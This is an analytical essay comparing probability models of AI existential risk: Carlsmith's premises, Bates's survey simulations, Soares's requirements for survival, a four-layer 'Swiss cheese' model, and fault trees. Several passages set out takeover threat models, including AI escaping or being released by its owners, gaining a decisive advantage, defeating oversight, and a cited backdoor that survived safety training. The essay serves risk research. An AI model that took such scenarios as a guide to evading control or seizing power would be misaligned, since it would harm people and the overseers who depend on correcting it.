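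In a related objection, a critic of the six premises argues that some of them aren't necessary for catastrophe. People might build an APS system out of curiosity or a desire for status even if the economic incentives were weak. Even if alignment added only a little to the cost of a system, companies that paid for it might slowly lose ground to those that didn't. If alignment turned out to be easy, someone could still use obedient AI to set up a dictatorship, or humanity could permanently commit itself to today's flawed values.

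The critic also thinks the fourth premise obscures most of what matters. It might be false because governments and developers agreed to wait until they knew how to align powerful systems, or because people had restricted access to computing power, improved cybersecurity and shut down dangerous training runs. Each of these would take considerable effort and coordination, but Carlsmith's 35% probability that the premise is false covers them all. On this view, avoiding catastrophe also requires a chain of conditions, and one premise being false doesn't ensure that they are met.

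The dictatorship and the premature commitment to today's values fall outside what Carlsmith set out to estimate, so they show only that his 5% isn't the total risk from AI. The system built out of curiosity is a more direct problem for the estimate, because it could lead to the catastrophe he has in mind while making one of his premises false. He accepts this and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound. He also mentions systems that people deploy by accident, and systems that seek power without quite qualifying as APS.

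The product leaves out catastrophes in futures where a premise is false, as the two-factor estimate does without its no-AGI term. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking catastrophes of this kind. At least one premise is false in about 95% of futures, so his adjustment implies a risk of about 1–2% in those futures. The critic's examples are reasons to doubt that this small adjustment is enough, but they don't establish a larger one. Carlsmith defends the premises as a fair division of his main uncertainties, and says that learning one was false would make him much less worried, at least for the next half-century. That could be true even if the premise weren't strictly necessary. If incentives were weak, for example, fewer people would probably build APS systems, and they might feel less pressure to deploy them early.

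### From single numbers to a distribution

Bates, who has a background in health economics, objected instead to giving each step a single probability. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for Beckstead's contest and posted online under the name Froolow, argues that this hides how uncertain people are, and that the uncertainty changes the answer. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's successor contest, although Schukraft cautions that the judges don't endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

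Bates searched forum archives for models that gave a probability to each step toward an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Bates then adapted Carlsmith's premises to the contest's question about loss of control. The new version drops the arrival premise and the 2070 deadline, and adds a requirement that nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic. Its result is therefore a conditional risk, and the closest figure in Carlsmith's model is the 7.9%, not the 5%.

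Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered the survey, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The average answers were:

- 97.2% for strong incentives;
- 72.8% for alignment being much harder;
- 62.5% for nobody ordering a catastrophe;
- 85.1% for AGI getting the chance to do a lot of damage;
- 57.0% for permanent disempowerment;
- 87.2% for that being an existential catastrophe.

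These multiply to 18.7%. The experts' averages multiply to 29.6%, mainly because they gave permanent disempowerment 75.9%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a single product could combine the views of six people. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no aliens although plausible estimates suggest there should be many. They showed that the *average* number of alien civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance of none.

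The simulated risks had a geometric mean of odds of about 1.6%. To calculate this average, we convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the root that matches the number of values, and convert the result back into a probability. The ordinary arithmetic mean of the same simulations was about 9.65%. According to Bates, just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates treated these proportions as the chances of living in different kinds of world, including a 33.2% chance of living in one where the risk is below 1%. (The version submitted to Open Philanthropy gives about 38% for very low risk, so this figure may have changed between versions.)

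Bates explains the low figures by pointing out that one low estimate can sharply reduce the product, and high estimates for other steps can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, but four at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give only 1.3%. The effect requires wide disagreement about the probabilities. When Bates instead varied Carlsmith's original probabilities by no more than 1%, the simulations gave almost the same answer as simple multiplication.

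A few answers account for much of that disagreement. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, which raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. Most of the simulated risks had seemed low partly because a few people gave very low answers to some steps, and the random mixing put those answers into many other people's chains.

### Why spread lowers one average and not another

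A smaller example with invented numbers shows what the simulations do. Suppose that catastrophe requires two steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, giving a mean of 60%. If the two probabilities vary independently, their product is 81% a quarter of the time, 27% half the time and 9% a quarter of the time. The median product is 27%, but the arithmetic mean is 36%, the same result as ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 60% by 60%.

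The arithmetic mean behaves this way for any number of independent steps, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means:

mean(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) × … × mean(pₙ)

So more spread can't lower the mean of the product if the mean of each step stays the same. Bates is right that one low answer keeps the product low even when the others are high. But sometimes all the answers are high, and those few large products make up for the many small ones.

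A geometric mean responds to ratios instead. Falling from 60% to 30% halves a probability, while rising from 60% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.5. The geometric mean of 30% and 90% is therefore √(0.3 × 0.9), or 52%, which is below their arithmetic mean of 60%. The two means would be equal only if there were no spread. The geometric mean for a chain of steps is the product of the steps' geometric means, so every uncertain step lowers the result further. Two such steps give 27%, and six give 2.0%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 4.7% for six.

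The median usually falls too. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a symmetric bell curve. The middle of that curve corresponds to the geometric mean of the product, so the median ends up nearby. If the curve is exactly bell-shaped and the logarithms have a combined variance of s²,

median = arithmetic mean × e^(−s²/2)

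Each uncertain step adds to s² and pushes the median further below the mean. This is only a rough guide when there are few steps or the probabilities are close to 100%.

Correlation does change the arithmetic mean. For two steps,

mean(p₁ × p₂) = mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) + covariance(p₁, p₂)

The covariance is positive when the two probabilities tend to be high or low together. In the invented example, if the steps are always both at 90% or both at 30%, the covariance is 9 percentage points. The mean product rises to 45%, because pairing the high values raises the mean more than pairing the low values lowers it.

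| Two steps (illustrative) | Arithmetic mean of product | Geometric mean of product | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certainly 60% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Each 30% or 90%, independently | 36% | 27% | 33% |
| Both 30% or both 90% | 45% | 27% | 39% |

The survey shows signs of such correlation. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds about 2.3%. Mixing answers from different respondents had given about 9.6% and 1.6%. Some of the difference may come from unanswered questions, but people who were pessimistic about one step probably tended to be pessimistic about others.

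One reader illustrated the problem with an imaginary optimist who gives 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick one of their two answers at random for each step, each step averages 54.5% and the average total is 2.6%. This mixing creates imaginary people who agree with the optimist about some steps and the pessimist about the rest, and nearly all of them give low totals.

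Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but judges the correlations in the survey too weak to overturn the general conclusion. There is some case for removing the correlations if they come from respondents' general optimism or pessimism, unrelated to AI. If they reflect a real connection between the steps, such as developers who are careless about both testing and deployment, then mixing the answers discards information and makes the arithmetic mean too low.

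The essay also exaggerates the effect of uncertainty by comparing 18.7% "with no uncertainty" to 1.6% with it. The 18.7% comes from averaging the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds and then multiplying. For likely steps, this average can exceed the arithmetic mean, because 99.9% represents far higher odds than 99%. In the example above, 30% and 90% average to 66% by this method, and two such steps multiply to 44%, compared with 36% using arithmetic means. When Bates used the arithmetic mean for every step of the survey, the product was 9.74%, almost the same as the simulations' arithmetic mean of 9.65%, so including the uncertainty hardly changed the arithmetic mean.

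### Which average should guide a bet?

Beckstead wanted probabilities that could serve as fair betting odds. A commenter on Bates's essay tested this with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B has a 99% chance of landing heads if A lands heads, and a 1% chance if A lands tails. Before either toss, the chance that B lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the chances of heads and tails don't add up to 100%.

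This is a good argument against taking the geometric mean of probabilities, but Bates had used odds. The odds here are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, whose geometric mean is even odds, or 50%. The commenter accepted the correction and offered a less symmetrical case. Your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you can press a button that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. At the arithmetic mean of 25%, pressing it gains you 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. But you lose $19 on average if your chance is 1% and gain $29 on average if it is 49%, and since these are equally likely, the $5 gain is correct.

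The same reasoning makes it hard to interpret 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Bates's figures include a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%. That possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, so the total probability can't be 1.6%. If the simulated worlds and their chances are right, someone betting on catastrophe should use 9.65%, which is below Beckstead's 15% but above the 7% needed to win a prize.

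The geometric mean of odds makes more sense for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. It gives proper weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which an arithmetic mean almost ignores. Bates could therefore defend the 1.6% as a summary of a community's opinions. But the simulated numbers would then be opinions, and half of them being below 3% would not show that we probably live in a low-risk world.

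Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue, with reasonable arguments on both sides, and that the whole distribution mattered more than any summary of it. In one of Bates's examples, houses in a neighbourhood each have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that a bad electrician wired some of them. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire, and the rest have 1%. For the average to be 10%, the electrician must have wired about 18% of the houses. Your own chance of a fire is still 10% until you learn more, but it is now worth finding out who wired your house, because you would act very differently if it was the bad electrician.

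This is a good reason to look at a distribution when it divides the world in a way that somebody could investigate, but it is less clear that Bates's survey did that. Suppose one respondent thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or nearly impossible, with a 1% chance. Both would answer 50%, though only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The survey asked for single probabilities, so the spread in its results measures how much the respondents disagreed, which may be quite different from how much the danger varies between the worlds we might be living in.

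## Does survival need everything to go right, or only one thing?

Nate Soares, who gave the highest risk estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks survival is hard, although Carlsmith's chain of six premises can make it look easy. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he argued that humanity must get three large things right and that failing at any of them can bring ruin. He considers ruin more than 90% likely. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead describes four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough. The two models differ mainly over what humanity could fall back on if something went wrong.

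### Soares's three requirements

Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the post because people kept asking why he expected humanity to hit such a small target as catastrophe. He answered that catastrophe is the large target and survival the small one. For humanity to survive, as he sees it:

- The world has to be in a state where AI can make things go well. Some strategy must exist for using an early AGI to prevent the world's destruction, a leading organisation must accept that strategy and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
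- Researchers have to solve technical alignment. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and they must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisations that build AGI first have to be sound. They must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, spot warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

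He lists about fifteen conditions under these headings and gives none of them a probability. With that many conditions, ruin can be likely even if each condition will probably hold. If fifteen independent conditions each had an 85% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 9%.

Soares calls this a toy model and names some of its gaps. Not every condition is necessary, since very good technical solutions might make up for poor organisations or poor international coordination. The model also assumes that humanity must face the alignment problem under time pressure. Humanity might avoid that if, say, accurate digital copies of human brains came before AGI, but Soares is too pessimistic about such alternatives to lower his estimate below 90%. His estimate leaves out misuse because he would be fairly optimistic about people who had already managed everything on his list.

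### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. AI destroys humanity only if all four of their layers fail. They see serious problems with each one:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. But more computing power has reliably improved AI, and AI may soon speed up AI research. Millions of human-level systems might also be dangerous without any of them being superintelligent.
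- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Decision-makers would have to believe in the danger, decide that it outweighs the benefits, and end a race in which each competitor gains by continuing.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals. Indifference to people would be enough. Yet indifferent systems might still compete with people for resources and control, and if they simply left Earth, companies would go back to building systems they could use.
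- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any powerful system that aims to destroy humanity. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human monitor or an off switch, and new abilities can outrun old protections.

If either plateau holds, the dangerous kind of AI never arrives. The first two layers therefore serve the same purpose as the arrival probability, but for "extremely powerful" AI, meaning AI capable of threatening humanity's survival, instead of AGI. A technical plateau also rules out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. The risk from less powerful AI is zero by definition, much as it was under Beckstead's clause.

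In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Vredenburgh doubts that a plateau would be enough for humanity to survive. If AI does its damage gradually, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, it could still contribute to a catastrophe after technical progress stops. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI led to extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to do so all along, and humanity was never on a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes the first layer harder to rely on, because AI research could stall well short of AGI without humanity being on a plateau in their sense.

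The time frame makes every layer harder too, because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. They note that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents held back reactors, but admit that no such reaction has shaped a technology for a thousand years. They are more lenient about what counts as survival, and count people as having survived if they keep a good deal of personal autonomy, even if AI has permanently taken political control. Some of these survival stories could be catastrophes under the broader definition of existential catastrophe.

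### What the four layers imply

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. They illustrate the method with five imaginary people. The middle columns give each person's probability that a layer succeeds if the earlier layers fail.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
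|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each layer, and the pessimist's risk is 6,561 times as high. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of only about three, though the paper applies the 6,561 ratio to those too. A sixth person, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success, should get a risk between about 32% and 81%. The paper puts the lower figure at 24%, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

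Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. They note that someone who is 80% confident in the two plateaus together must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk below 5%. This is a useful check on a person's beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are unreasonable. Giving each layer a 70% chance of working brings the total risk below 1%. The case for a risk above 5% therefore depends much more on the problems they raise for each layer than on the number of layers.

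Leonard Dung, another commentator, argued that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way the list omits. He suggested a world with many superintelligent systems, where aligned ones keep misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept both points and are willing to add a fifth story, but they doubt the omission matters much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away. A fifth story with a hypothetical 20% chance of success would lower the pessimist's risk from 66% to 52%, and the moderate optimist's from 6.25% to 5%.

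Vredenburgh objects that the method could instead underestimate the risk, and so fail to give an upper bound, if AI can destroy humanity while a layer holds. The definition of a technical plateau rules this out, so the bound's reliability depends on how well the reader understands how demanding that definition is.

### How correlation changes each model

Soares's model multiplies three lowish probabilities to get a tiny chance of survival. He anticipated the objection that this treats the requirements as independent when they are probably correlated. He agreed that they are correlated, and wrote that "our survival probability is greater than the product" of the separate chances. He thinks the main common cause is humanity's general competence, because a civilisation that could solve one of these problems would be more likely to solve the others.

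Suppose there is a 20% chance that institutions are competent, in which case each of three tasks succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise each succeeds only 20% of the time. Once we know which case we are in, the tasks are independent. These figures are illustrative. The chance that all three succeed is

0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 14.6% + 0.6% = 15.2%

The average success rate for a single task is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. Multiplying three of these averages gives 0.34³, or 3.9%. This is nearly four times too low because each success is evidence that the institutions are competent. After one success, the chance that they are competent rises from 20% to 53%, so the second task has a 57% chance of success rather than 34%. After two successes, the third has a 78% chance.

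The same common cause has the opposite effect when one success is enough. Competent institutions would almost never fail at all three tasks, but incompetent ones would about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

| Chance of survival (illustrative) | Tasks independent at 34% | Tasks share a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks must succeed | 4% | 15% |
| One success is enough | 71% | 59% |

So correlation makes Soares's model less pessimistic and the four-layer model less optimistic, compared with multiplying stand-alone probabilities. The results, 15% and 59%, are still far apart.

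Soares adds that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That is true only if a competent humanity would almost certainly succeed at everything. With ten tasks instead of three, the chance of succeeding at all of them in the example falls to about 7%, because even competent institutions would fail at least one about two-thirds of the time. Treating the tasks as independent would still be a much bigger mistake, since ten independent tasks at 34% each would all succeed only 0.002% of the time.

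He is not hopeful about competence, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19. By his account, it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. One bad response to a pandemic is limited evidence about AI, but it suggests that high stakes don't guarantee a sensible response.

Cappelen and colleagues allow for dependence by making every probability conditional. They give the example of being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. To estimate your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send one *if the first doesn't*. If a storm is keeping the first boat in port, the second probably isn't coming either. A reader who fills in the table with general impressions of each layer could easily miss this dependence.

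At one point they call the problems facing the four layers "structurally independent", but later admit some overlap. Fallible safeguards make both alignment and oversight hard to guarantee, and AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and control.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) study this problem among technical safeguards. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them share ways of failing. For example, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety might defeat several at once. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment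 in which three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

Their comparison is theoretical and covers techniques for aligning AI, not Cappelen and colleagues' four layers. It gives little reason to think that a technical plateau would fail for the same reasons as alignment. There is a much stronger case that failures of alignment and oversight are correlated, and those are the two layers that matter once powerful AI exists.

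### What Carlsmith thinks survival requires

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares had already questioned how Carlsmith structured his estimate. He suspected that the 5% came partly from requiring so many steps for catastrophe, since a cautious 50% at each of six steps gives only 1 in 64. Carlsmith had also estimated the chance that humanity avoids each step, but Soares didn't consider this a check, because it was the same model with the probabilities reversed. He wanted Carlsmith to compare his list of conditions for catastrophe with a list of conditions for survival.

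As an example, Soares said surviving to 2070 might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

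Carlsmith replied that humanity probably doesn't need all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the problem if it is fairly easy. If, for illustration, humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30% = 46%, about twice Soares's figure. Critics found the same kind of gap in Carlsmith's own model.

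Carlsmith also thinks some arguments really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply several small probabilities. He thinks a good argument has as many steps as the subject requires, and that any common cause should be its own premise. The competence example above does this by first asking whether institutions are competent.

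But he doubts that competence connects everything. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, seems to have little to do with when AGI arrives or how well governments respond. If alignment in the example has an independent 34% chance of success, and competence affects only the other two tasks, the chance that all three succeed falls from 15% to about 7%. Soares could answer that his requirement is that researchers solve alignment in time, which depends on their competence as well as on how hard the problem is.

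The format explains much less of their disagreement than Soares suspected. In the same review he gave his own probabilities for the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
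| All three | 5% | 77% |

Both men used the same chain of required steps. If APS systems become feasible, the last two premises imply a 7% risk for Carlsmith and a 90% risk for Soares. (Soares's quick answers to all six premises multiplied to 69%, which suggests that the number of steps had some effect on him too.)

Soares and Carlsmith gave different estimates partly because they disagree about what people can learn as AI develops. Soares expects little time between the first dangerous system and disaster, so he thinks researchers need to foresee the problems. Carlsmith expects years of work with weaker systems that reveal how alignment fails, and he thinks developers will limit a system's influence when they see trouble. He therefore thinks researchers can learn from experience some of what Soares says they must foresee.

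They also disagree about warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so humanity probably won't get a warning that large. If it did, he expects people would waste it, as he thinks they wasted COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on risky virus research. Carlsmith found the virus example fairly compelling, and said he might revise his estimates to link severe damage more closely with full disempowerment. But he again pointed to the reaction against nuclear power, and suggested that incompetence can help when it takes the form of excessive fear of new technology.

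### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe. Eli Lifland, in a related complaint, thinks we should also ask whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely later. He compares this to a board game, where good players plan for a position from which they can expect to win. One such position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, safe AI systems that watch for dangerous ones, and a lot of alignment research.

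He thinks Carlsmith's question makes the risk look smaller than it is. It encourages readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether people could stop it, but humanity is safe only if *no* developer deploys such a system. If that is hard to achieve, the right probabilities for some of Carlsmith's premises may be very high, yet people hesitate to give such numbers because doing so feels overconfident.

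Carlsmith replied that the question of how humanity reaches a good future is too broad, since it includes misuse, disappointing futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He conceded that his report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe.

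How much this matters depends on the deadline. A shaky truce between developers could last until 2070, so humanity could avoid catastrophe by then without a permanent solution. But Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and a truce that might collapse in any decade would give almost no protection over that period. They require a ban to be stable, and they worry that even perfectly safe AI wouldn't be stable, because researchers would be tempted by its success to build something more powerful. Their layers therefore already require something close to the lasting safety that Lifland asks for.

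### The premise that Soares leaves out

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares never states one of his post's most important premises, that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Soares treats this as nearly certain. The commenter added that an AI might do things people don't want without causing human extinction, so an alignment failure isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe.

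The estimate falls substantially if missing a requirement might not lead to ruin. Suppose there is an 8% chance that all three of Soares's requirements are met, and a 70% chance that a misaligned AGI defeats humanity if they aren't. The probability of ruin is then 0.92 × 0.7 = 64%, rather than the 92% it would be if defeat were certain. Both inputs are invented, but Soares can keep his estimate above 90% only if he is almost certain that humanity would lose when a requirement isn't met.

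Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger thinks that AI could outclass people in science and engineering in much the same way, and that the computers to run it may already exist.

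Bensinger accepts that Go doesn't prove this. The game has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of practice games without touching the physical world, while an AI trying to defeat humanity might need laboratories, materials and helpers. Soares's review of Carlsmith's report gives a more specific account, in which an AI designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith said such stories become harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability, though he thought dangers nobody has imagined might matter more. Bensinger gives good reasons to expect AI to become much better than people at some kinds of thinking, but they don't justify near-certainty that the first misaligned AGI would win.

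Svarc (2025) similarly objects in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries are deterred partly by the damage their rivals could do, and that people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. But they are sympathetic to the general point, and say they claim only that alignment has a substantial chance of failing.

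### Which conditions can replace others?

The number of conditions doesn't determine how dangerous AI is. The pessimist in the table expects humanity to be destroyed even though any one of four layers would save it. Soares's three requirements are all necessary, but if they were independent and each had a 97% chance of being met, the probability of ruin would be only about 9%.

The two models also group the conditions differently. For Soares, solving alignment means finding a technical solution, which is useless if careless organisations ignore it. For Cappelen and colleagues, alignment succeeds only if the powerful systems people build have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. That would usually require both a solution and developers who use it, so most of Soares's conditions fall within this one layer. A ban also has several requirements, since decision-makers must recognise the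 danger, give it priority and cooperate.

The factual disagreement is about what would happen if people failed to align powerful AI in time.

| Could this save humanity without alignment? | Soares | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes powerful enough | His model assumes otherwise | Yes, if the barriers last |
| People refuse to build or deploy it | Mainly a way to gain time for alignment research | Yes, if the ban lasts |
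| People detect and disable dangerous systems | Not among his conditions, and he expects an early misaligned AGI to win | Yes, though they think it unlikely to work for long |

If the alignment layer has an 8% chance of success, the total risk stays above 90% only if the other three layers together have at most about a 2% chance of saving humanity. A moderate optimist who gives each of those three a 50% chance puts their combined chance at 87.5%. The comparison is rough because Soares's estimate covers our lifetimes and the optimist's covers thousands of years, but it shows how much the total risk depends on the alternatives to alignment.

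Even Soares thinks time matters. In his review of Carlsmith's report, he said that most of humanity's chance of surviving to 2070 came from AI taking longer to arrive than he expected, and that the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070. So delay could help, but only if people used the extra time to meet his other requirements.

Evidence that people can contain a capable misaligned system would count heavily against Soares's estimate, because his list leaves out that way to survive. The optimists in the four-layer model rely on either alignment or oversight to work when the other fails, so evidence that the same weaknesses defeat both would count against them.

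## How do several routes and repeated attempts add up?

People who call AI risk disjunctive can mean either that catastrophe might come by any of several routes, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by a misaligned system, or that developers might build many dangerous systems over the years and one failure would be enough. Either way, the total risk is usually higher than the risk from one route or one project. How much higher depends on how much the routes overlap and whether the projects tend to fail for the same reasons.

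### One menu, many scenarios

In the usual story of AI takeover, a research group builds AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and seizes the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, agrees with critics that any of this story's many details could be wrong, but answers that other stories end just as badly. The AI might not have to escape, for example, because its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, or because they felt sure it was safe. It could even remain an adviser to a company, if its advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

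An AI could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent if it had what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. How much skill is dangerous depends on the world's defences. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that his post summarises, Sotala says these capabilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Some of his routes could therefore contribute to the no-AGI term, although the post mostly discusses AGI.

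In his summary table, a scenario combines one of two levels of strategic advantage, one of nine sources of capability, one of nine ways to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several. That makes 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 324 combinations, before considering when the AI turns against people. Some of them may make little sense.

The large number of combinations doesn't mean the risk is high. Six of the nine ways to gain autonomy are different reasons for releasing an AI voluntarily. Listing them separately creates more scenarios, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to release an AI. The list is more useful for correcting the opposite mistake, which is to reject one scenario and conclude that there is no risk. Someone who had considered only escape should raise their estimate of the risk when they realise that an owner might release the AI.

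Sotala also counts disasters that fall short of existential ones. His "major strategic advantage" is enough to threaten a catastrophe, which he defines as serious worldwide harm with at least ten million deaths. The chance of such a catastrophe is therefore not the same as the chance of an existential one.

### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers use fault trees to study how accidents happen in nuclear power stations and other complex systems. The accident goes at the top, with its possible causes branching below. An AND gate means every cause beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough.

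Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, give a small tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence. Four conditions meet at an AND gate:

- Superintelligence is physically possible.
- Someone builds it, *either* directly *or* by building a "seed" AI that improves itself.
- It gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
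- It acts unsafely, which requires *both* unsafe goals *and* nothing to deter it.

Their example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of being possible. If it is, people have a 10% chance of building it directly and a separate 30% chance of reaching it through self-improvement. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%. Suppose also that the chance of a decisive advantage is 50%, the chance of unsafe goals is 40%, and the chance that nothing deters the AI is 90%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. The risk is then

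0.8 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 5.3%

An analyst who forgot about self-improvement would use 10% instead of 37% and get 1.4%. Leaving a cause out of an OR gate lowers the estimate, while leaving a condition out of an AND gate raises it.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a much larger tree, with six required conditions and many alternatives beneath them. Its possible seed AIs include AGI and a program that is worse than people at most things but exceptionally good at AI research. A catastrophe in this tree could therefore begin with something that isn't AGI, although the superintelligence that followed would count as AGI under most definitions.

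For some safety measures, Barrett and Baum couldn't tell whether an AND gate or an OR gate was right, so they drew one labelled "AND/OR?". Developers could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, and they could also correct its goals while it improves. Either measure might be enough, or success might require both. If each measure has an illustrative, independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 9% if either is enough and 51% if both are needed. Soares disagrees with Cappelen and colleagues about the same question on a larger scale. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. If the two versions are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 30%.

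Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assigned numbers to the larger tree to compare the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They chose the numbers themselves to represent what each man had written.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 60% | 50% |
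| People fail to give it safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% |
| All three | 51% | 10% |

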